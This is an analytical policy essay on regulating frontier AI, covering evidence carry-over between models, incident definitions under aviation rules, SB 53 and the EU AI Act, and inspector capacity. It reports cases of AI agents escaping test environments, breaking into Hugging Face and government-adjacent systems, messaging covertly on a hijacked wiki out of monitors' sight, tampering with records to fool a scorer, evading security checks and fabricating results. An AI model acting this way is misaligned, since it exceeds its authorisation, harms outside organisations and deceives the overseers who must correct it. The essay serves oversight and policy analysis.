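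Findings about behaviour are harder to sort, because developers try to improve behaviour and may also make it worse by accident. OpenAI tested how often its models refuse *jailbreaks*, which are requests disguised to get past safeguards, in this case to get forbidden hacking help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so someone relying on the old figure would have been too pessimistic about the new model.

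The evidence conflicts on whether GPT-6 Astra keeps to its instructions. OpenAI's safety overview describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI found in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper without permission with software that others depend on. Both findings may be right, since the tests differ. A model can improve on average and still get worse in one kind of situation, so an inspector can't apply a single correction to all the results from earlier models.

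### A ceiling on the value of a long record

A simple model shows what happens when experience loses value with each replacement. Suppose every generation of AI gives T hours of experience before the next one arrives, and half the value of the older evidence carries over each time. The current generation contributes T hours, the previous one T/2, the one before that T/4, and so on. The usable total is

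T(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...).

Each new term adds half the remaining difference between the total and 2T, so the total never exceeds 2T however long the record gets. Five generations already give about 1.94T, so the next fifty years of experience could add only 3%.

For any carry-over share *r* below 1, the usable record cannot exceed T/(1 − *r*). The table shows the usable record in months, assuming a new generation every four months.

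| Share that carries over | After 1 year | After 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 75% | 9.3 | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 38 | 40 |
| 100% | 12 | 120 | none |

A long record is much more useful than a short one only when a high share of experience carries over from one model to the next. At 50%, extending a record from one year to ten adds the equivalent of one month of relevant experience. A fleet of reactors that changes little is near the bottom of the table, where the share is high, so its regulators can draw on decades of experience.

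In this model, the amount of change in a year matters much more than the number of releases. Suppose a developer splits the same amount of change into twice as many releases, one every two months. If half the value still survives every four months, about 71% must survive each release, and the ceiling falls only from 8 months to 6.8.

The strongest objection to the calculation is that T can be enormous. A popular model may have more conversations in a week than all the world's airliners have flights in a year, and even a few months of that will expose many common faults. But ordinary conversations are weak evidence of how a model will behave when it works as an agent inside the developer's own network for days, or when a skilled attacker targets it. T has to count experience of the situation that worries the inspector, and the newest models may have very little of it.

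### What would justify a carry-over share

The 50% figure is invented. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they add patients from an old trial to a new one, and one of their methods, the *power prior*, counts each old patient as a fraction of a new one. They can defend the fraction by showing that the two trials used similar patients, doses and measurements. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise cite a shared engine. An AI developer can't justify a fraction this way with a list of training changes.

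Testers could check old findings against new models by taking fifty findings about one generation and counting how many hold for the next. If forty hold, 80% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a similar finding will carry over to the following generation. They would need separate counts for abilities, inabilities and behaviour, and probably for each area of risk, because the results for GPT-6 Astra moved in different directions.

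A share calculated from past model replacements applies to the next one only if the next change is of similar size, and there is little reason in 2026 to expect that. Testers also have to test the new model to find out whether the old evidence applies to it, which is much of the work the old evidence was supposed to save. The count is still useful because it could show which findings rarely change, so that testers with five days could leave those until last.

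### If change is steady, can inspectors allow for it?

Old evidence about a changing system keeps some value if the change is predictable. Engineers who know how fast a pipe corrodes can work out when to replace it. According to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. If the capabilities of frontier models in general also rise steadily, inspectors could set an expiry date for each finding.

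AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides a trend that could be used to estimate how long a safety finding will hold as new models appear. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. Suppose an inspector finds that a model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as those that would be worrying. At that rate, models would take two doublings to reach the worrying length, so the finding should last 16 months.

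By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which shortens the useful life of the finding to about nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Other estimates support the general direction. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months since 2024, and AISI derived 4.2 months for software tasks from data by the evaluator METR. These figures are precise enough to show that a two-year-old finding is no longer useful, but not to predict within a few months when a finding will go out of date.

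A steady index can also hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step of a 32-step attack right, independently of the other steps, and cannot retry. At 90% per step, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. This rises to 19% at 95% per step and 72% at 99%. Real models can retry a failed step, but the example shows how gradual improvement can turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that usually works. AISI says that its trends do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

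Inspectors can get earlier notice by recording partial success. The second-best model in April never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of its 32 steps.

DeepMind's index is also limited because it combines many abilities, while an inspector usually cares about only a few. On a separate index published by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tie does not show whether Claude Opus 5.5 could solve Zero Energy, and neither do AISI's December results, which covered only OpenAI's models. On DeepMind's index, the company's own Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

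Forecasting works better for models that lag behind the leading ones. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap persists, tests of today's leading models give about half a year's warning of what will be available to everyone.

### Shared training and recurring faults

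Successive models also have a lot in common. Developers build them with similar methods, which can produce the same faults again, even at different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it may learn ways of earning the reward that its trainers did not intend, such as cheating on a test.

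The two accounts are also similar in their details. Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task, and kept assuming it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a better score rather than a longer-term scheme. Someone who had studied either case would have known what to look for in the other.

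This restores much of the value of experience, though mainly as a guide to where to look. Inspectors can test any new model for cheating, and for whether it changes course when a supposed simulation turns out to be real. Both companies also built monitors that can stop an agent when it does something suspicious, and these may well stay useful for several generations of models. How often the fault occurs is much less likely to carry over, because developers change their training to reduce it. Its consequences also depend on what the model can do. Cheating mostly just spoils the test if the model can't get out of its test environment, but it could do serious damage to other people if the model can break into a hardened network.

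OpenAI already reuses some experience from earlier testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks that people had found in earlier testing periods and searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers. Old failures make good tests because each gives the developer something specific to try again, but the developer can rerun only those that somebody noticed and recorded.

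## What counts as an AI incident, and who learns of it?

Aviation authorities settled decades ago which events people must report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules in Annex 13 to the treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, an accident is an event that happens between the time the first person boards an aircraft to fly and the time the last one gets off, and that has at least one of three results: someone dies or is seriously injured; the aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength or handling and would normally need major repair; or the aircraft goes missing or comes down where nobody can reach it.

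Annex 13 also specifies what the terms in this definition cover. Most broken bones count as serious injuries, but a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose does not. A death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. Damage confined to a single engine and small dents in the aircraft's skin do not count. Two officials would therefore rarely disagree about whether an event was an accident.

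Applying the test requires almost no theory of why the event happened. Investigators look for the cause afterwards, and the event remains an accident even if they never find it. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. The Malaysian government declared it an accident under Annex 13 in January 2015, before searchers had found any wreckage.

An airline could hardly keep such an event secret. Controllers and waiting relatives expect the aircraft at a certain time, and the wreckage usually lies on land the airline does not own. The country where the accident happened must also quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based.

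Near misses are harder to define, even in aviation. Annex 13 has a separate category, the "serious incident", for events with a high probability of an accident. Deciding how probable an accident was takes judgement, so ICAO lists examples, such as near collisions and take-offs from a closed runway.

### What California and the EU count

California's main law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, took a different approach. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of event:

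- Someone gains access to a frontier model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
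- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident, even though the thieves could use the copy for years.

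The bill's sponsors narrowed it to address objections, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes. One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several kinds of harm (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that companies have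 criticised many of the terms as vague or undefined.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail for companies that sign it. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also watch outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, for incidents involving their models.

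| | Aviation accident | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | One death or serious injury | One death or bodily injury from interference with weights or loss of control; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries for a catastrophic risk | One death or serious harm to health |
| Property damage | Damage that would normally need major repair | More than $1 billion | "Serious harm" |
| Events without injury or damage | A missing aircraft | Deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
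| Deadline | As fast as possible | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |

New York's RAISE Act sets another deadline, 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But a deadline only helps once somebody knows there is something to report, and the EU AI Act and SB 53 make this harder than Annex 13 does because they define an incident partly by its cause. A death counts under the EU Act only if an AI system led to it, and under SB 53 only if it came about in one of the ways the law lists. The developer therefore has to do part of the investigation before it knows whether it has an incident. SB 53's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that has not yet linked a death to one of the listed causes has not missed the deadline.

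### Eight weeks from first sign to recognition

In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

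| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees unauthorised messages between agents and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and they take it offline. |
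| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops the activity. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about an intrusion by an AI agent. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face. |
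| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, which includes the warnings from May and June. |

OpenAI recognised that its own models were responsible nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and about eight weeks after the first sign of trouble. The two companies made the connection by sharing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had replaced after the attack.

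By early July, the OpenAI team that had seen the forbidden internet access in May knew part of the story, and the staff who handled the June alert knew another part. But the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

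A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about suspicious activity during one may look like the test working as intended, which helps explain the decision of 27 June. Reactor operators do not have this problem, because they do not run a reactor to see whether it will melt down. AI developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, so their staff have to decide whether the activity behind each alarm is within the test's limits.

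If the law had required OpenAI to report the forbidden internet access of late May within 15 days, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. If the first reportable event had been the June alert, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline for the same alert would have expired on 30 June. An early report would have given a second group of people the chance to question the decision to continue, but it would have helped only if someone at the receiving agency had understood it and acted.

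The public account also grew over time. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an intrusion at one company. A week later it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services in the same incident. The May and June warnings became public only in August. Investigators usually learn more as they go, so this isn't necessarily evasion, but a regulator that received only one early report would have underestimated the incident's scope. The EU code addresses this sensibly with updates every four weeks and a final report.

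### Why the laws fitted badly

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's text largely supports them. There is no sign that anyone was hurt, and OpenAI said the intrusion did not affect its customers' data. Even a serious intrusion at one company would usually fall far short of $1 billion in damage.

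It is less clear whether the condition about deception is met. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside researchers found agents tampering with records of their own actions, mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the researchers found agents evading automated security checks. The test was built to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion for deliberate tests may not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about that, which makes the condition a poor basis for deciding within 15 days whether to report.

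OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. SB 53 already covers many unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Extending the law to earlier stages of development would therefore change little if the harm conditions stayed the same.

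The more useful part of OpenAI's request is its proposed definition, which would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording includes the intrusion at Hugging Face and does not require an injury. In October, Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported on a hearing at which legislators questioned AI executives. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

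The Next Web points out a different difficulty in Europe: the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part. In one case, agents using it copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Article 55 might therefore cover part of the intrusion, if Sol was on the EU market at the time and the effects were serious enough.

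The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, a signatory, could easily have met that deadline if it ran from 20 July, because the company disclosed the incident publicly the next day. A shorter deadline would not have helped in the preceding weeks, when OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing.

So SB 53 probably covered the model but not what it did, and the EU's rules may have the opposite gap. Legislatures can fix both gaps without a better understanding of how AI models work. They can drop the requirement for injury, and they can make the duty to report begin when a developer starts using a model internally.

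### The disclosures that followed

Other cases came out within weeks. On 31 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Meta disclosed similar behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

In September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that none of the monitoring in place had caught it. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, although Reuters established that its leadership had known for weeks.

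OpenAI then filed an incident report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The wiki case is hard to classify under the EU's definition because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. The Next Web argues that no clear deadline applies to unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence. OpenAI's filing suggests that companies may sometimes report more than the law clearly requires, at least when the press has already covered the event.

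PYMNTS quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. The company soon introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing it, and published six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. On 25 September it said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

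The government cases were milder than the Hugging Face incident. Agents found access keys for a Department of Education data service but gathered only public information. Other agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that attempt, and the department found no effect on its website or databases.

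In several of these cases, someone other than the developer noticed first. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and researchers with no official role found the wiki. SB 53 partly allows for this by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents too. But the state must review reports from developers, and can choose whether to review those from the public.

A report to the state would not necessarily reach other developers either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will summarise them without names in a yearly report starting in 2027. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and security details. But a yearly summary is slow when developers replace their models every few months and can have similar training faults at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Unless they chose to publish,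 AI developers in 2026 could warn only their own staff, much like airlines before NASA's confidential reporting scheme.

### One list of events, several totals

News reports often mention these events together with results from stress tests, which show what a model might do. When AISI asks a model to break into a simulated network and it succeeds, the model has followed its instructions and nobody outside the test is at risk. The same actions against a real company are an incident. A failed attempt on a real target is also an incident if nobody authorised it, although it causes no harm.

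A broad definition treats an incident as any event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The table applies this definition and three narrower ones to five events. Apart from California's decision on the Hugging Face intrusion, the legal entries are interpretations of the texts, and no court has tested these interpretations.

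| Event | Broad definition | SB 53 | EU "serious incident" | OpenAI's proposed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access inside OpenAI, late May | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Yes | No, according to the state | Arguable | Yes |
| Messages on the German wiki | Yes | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not |
| Public SEC information posted elsewhere | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No |
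| Deception in a test designed to provoke it | No | No | No | No |

The broad definition gives four incidents, SB 53 probably none, the EU definition between none and two, and OpenAI's wording one or two. Someone could therefore truthfully tell a legislator either that California had no reportable incidents among these events or that there were four incidents.

The evaluator METR counted more incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or gained access rights they should not have had. Others made up results or tried to hide what they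 had done.

The number 44 is good evidence that such behaviour occurs at several companies, and it comes from information that outsiders rarely get. It is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, because 44 incidents in a thousand tasks would be very different from 44 in a billion. An agent that invents a result and an agent that escapes from its test environment each add one to the total, although the second is usually more alarming. The count also depends on judging whether an agent acted "deliberately", which is harder than judging whether an aircraft needs major repair.

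Even people who agree on a definition may disagree about what to count as one incident. These lists usually count the Hugging Face intrusion as one. Forlini reports that about 700 agents took part, out of 1,200 that had exchanged some 70,000 messages. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis. This problem rarely arises in aviation, where each aircraft is a natural unit. But a group of AI agents can divide one attack among hundreds of copies, so a regulator that counted agents would report a figure hundreds of times larger than one that counted victims.

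### When the cause is in doubt

A series of technology failures in November 2026 had no clear explanation, unlike the earlier events, whose causes were all eventually identified. The Associated Press described them that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

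After the summer's outages, many people wondered whether AI was involved. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching security flaws that AI had found. Organisations were rushing to install such patches, which can break systems when installed in a hurry.

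Whether the NSA's outage counts as an AI incident depends on how far back one traces its cause. The AI appears to have worked correctly and found real flaws, and people then installed the repairs. The EU definition covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, but only if the system first has an incident or malfunction, so it probably excludes the outage. A researcher studying how AI affects the reliability of government computers would want to include it.

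Denials are hard to check in such cases. An organisation whose staff use AI to write and install software may need weeks to find out whether a bad change came from a person, a model or both, and it may not have kept the records needed to tell. A regulator could usefully follow aviation's approach and require a report on any long outage in an important service, whatever the cause, then have investigators look for AI's part in it. The grounding of flights was obvious within minutes, so nobody would have needed a theory about AI to start an inquiry.

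### Other industries had to build their definitions

Defenders of transferring existing safety institutions to AI can answer that no industry began with good definitions. ICAO adopted the first version of Annex 13 in 1951, about thirty years after regular airline services began, and has amended it many times since. It later extended the definition of an accident to drones, which meant deciding when a flight begins if nobody boards.

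Medicine took even longer. Patients often die in hospital of the illness that brought them there, so a death alone does not show that anything went wrong. In 2002 the National Quality Forum, a US nonprofit, partly addressed this problem by publishing a list of 27 serious events that hospitals should report, including surgery on the wrong part of the body and leaving an object inside a patient. The following year Minnesota required hospitals to report the listed events, and the forum later revised the list.

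Such a list does not require agreement on a general theory of medical error, because whether a surgeon operated on the wrong knee is a matter of fact. An equivalent for AI might include an agent reaching the internet from a test environment against its developer's rules, or using another organisation's login credentials without permission. Under that list, the late-May event at OpenAI would have been reportable as soon as the team saw it, without anyone having to predict what would follow. The idea of unauthorised access to a computer is also fairly stable. It meant much the same before modern AI models existed, and it will probably still apply after several more generations of them.

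Such a list would mean more reports for regulators to read, and companies may object that there would be too many trivial ones to handle. But NASA's confidential scheme handles around 100,000 reports a year from people in aviation. Most are about events in which nobody was hurt, and they are useful because they arrive before a crash.

Cybersecurity gives less reason to expect governments to agree on a list soon. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Aviation could spend decades refining its definitions because aircraft changed slowly. If AI regulators take four years to settle theirs, most of the models they had in mind when they started will be out of date.

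They will also need developers to specify what agents may do as clearly as air traffic controllers specify a pilot's altitude. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent described the activity as only "potentially outside intended scope" in recorded reasoning that OpenAI published, even though the activity was breaking into another company.

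## Can inspectors keep up with AI developers?

An incident report is useful only if its recipient can judge it. Those who doubt that existing safety institutions will work for AI say inspectors will judge these reports badly, because developers know more about their models and outsiders cannot close the gap. That gap consists of several problems with different remedies: inspectors may lack staff or money, work too slowly, be refused access by developers, or not understand what they see.

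### Staff and money

After recent staff losses, the NRC has roughly 2,350 employees, or about 25 for each of the country's approximately 95 operating reactors. Many work on new designs, waste or radioactive materials, so fewer than 25 watch any one plant. The public bodies that test frontier models are much smaller. The AI figures below are approximate and mostly from 2025.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it compel a developer or operator to cooperate? |
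|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,350 | just under $1 billion | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | more than 100 technical staff | £66 million | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | a few dozen | $10 million | No |
| EU AI Office | more than 125 | €46.5 million at its launch | Yes, since August 2026 |

AI inspectors are better funded than the totals suggest. If six companies are at or near the frontier, AISI's budget is £11 million (about $14 million) per company, while the NRC spends about $10 million per reactor. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has less than $2 million per company. But a developer with thousands of employees is much harder to inspect than one reactor because there is far more to examine.

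Money is probably the easiest shortage to fix. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and AI developers that spend billions on computing power could easily pay for their own inspection. Experienced people are harder to find. The NRC can hire from the Navy's nuclear programme, but almost nobody outside the AI developers has trained a frontier model, and the developers pay far more than governments do. AISI has recruited some of the developers' former staff, so governments can hire such people, at least in small numbers.

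### Speed

Independent evaluators already had little time to test models before release in 2025, and that time later shrank to as little as five days. METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 model than the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR concluded that testing abilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Early versions give testers time to prepare, but some results from them may not hold for the final model.

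Inspectors face a release deadline only if the release triggers the inspection. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the source of the count of 44 incidents, METR assessed companies over a fixed period, regardless of what they were about to release, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. But a periodic review can miss a problem that develops just after it ends. The public report came out in May, and by then OpenAI's agents had begun using forbidden message boards during training.

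### Models that stay inside the company

Testing before release also misses models that nobody plans to release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and to keep some of them internal permanently. They argued that policymakers who look only at external deployment have a "serious blind spot".

Models that companies use internally may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Companies also use them for AI research, so a model that secretly worked against its developer could influence later models. A model can even act on the outside world during training, before there is a release for a regulator to approve. A nuclear operator, by contrast, needs a licence to load fuel, and the reactor cannot melt down until the fuel is loaded.

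In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November 2026, Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had made public. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

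Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources were anonymous and some may have wanted to influence the debate, but neither company denied in its reply that the stronger models exist. There is also public evidence of such models: an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An inspector who tests only released models is therefore testing weaker models than the ones developers have internally.

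Existing law may cover more of what happens inside companies than people assume. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and the EU and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. Other industries also have rules for products still in development, such as experimental aircraft and new drugs. But a legal right to inspect is only useful if somebody exercises it, and without that right even elected officials can fail to get answers. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

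### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, between 29 July and 16 August |
| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the records from 7 July onwards |
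| Questions covered | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Questions left out | How training produced the behaviour, how well safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and fixes were adequate |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| The main model | Investigators could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either |
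| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. This may have been the most serious part of the incident, but the closing date excluded it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI says little about it. OpenAI had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but Forlini notes that the report omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

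In some ways OpenAI gave more than it had promised. The original plan was a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set, which they said greatly strengthened the work. But OpenAI limited them to publishing 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained over 100. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

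Greenblatt (2026) called the access an "excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But according to a footnote in METR's report, the investigators knew that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board does not face this problem, because an airline cannot decide whether the board will investigate its next crash.

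Some critics blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and objected that it was taking credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the same access as the transportation board and to control what they publish, and suggested that the law should require this for sufficiently serious incidents. METR has also called for more access, according to The Decoder, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

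### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and that OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

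OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also gives the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

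Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared. The dismissals may have been justified, since a company that lets inspectors in still has secrets to protect, and some details about a model could help an attacker. But the researchers also warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If that is true, inspectors will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

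US law forbids nuclear companies to punish workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. California's SB 53 similarly protects some AI safety staff who go to state or federal authorities. METR is a private nonprofit, so an AI company's employee who talks to METR has to rely on that company's rules about what may be shared.

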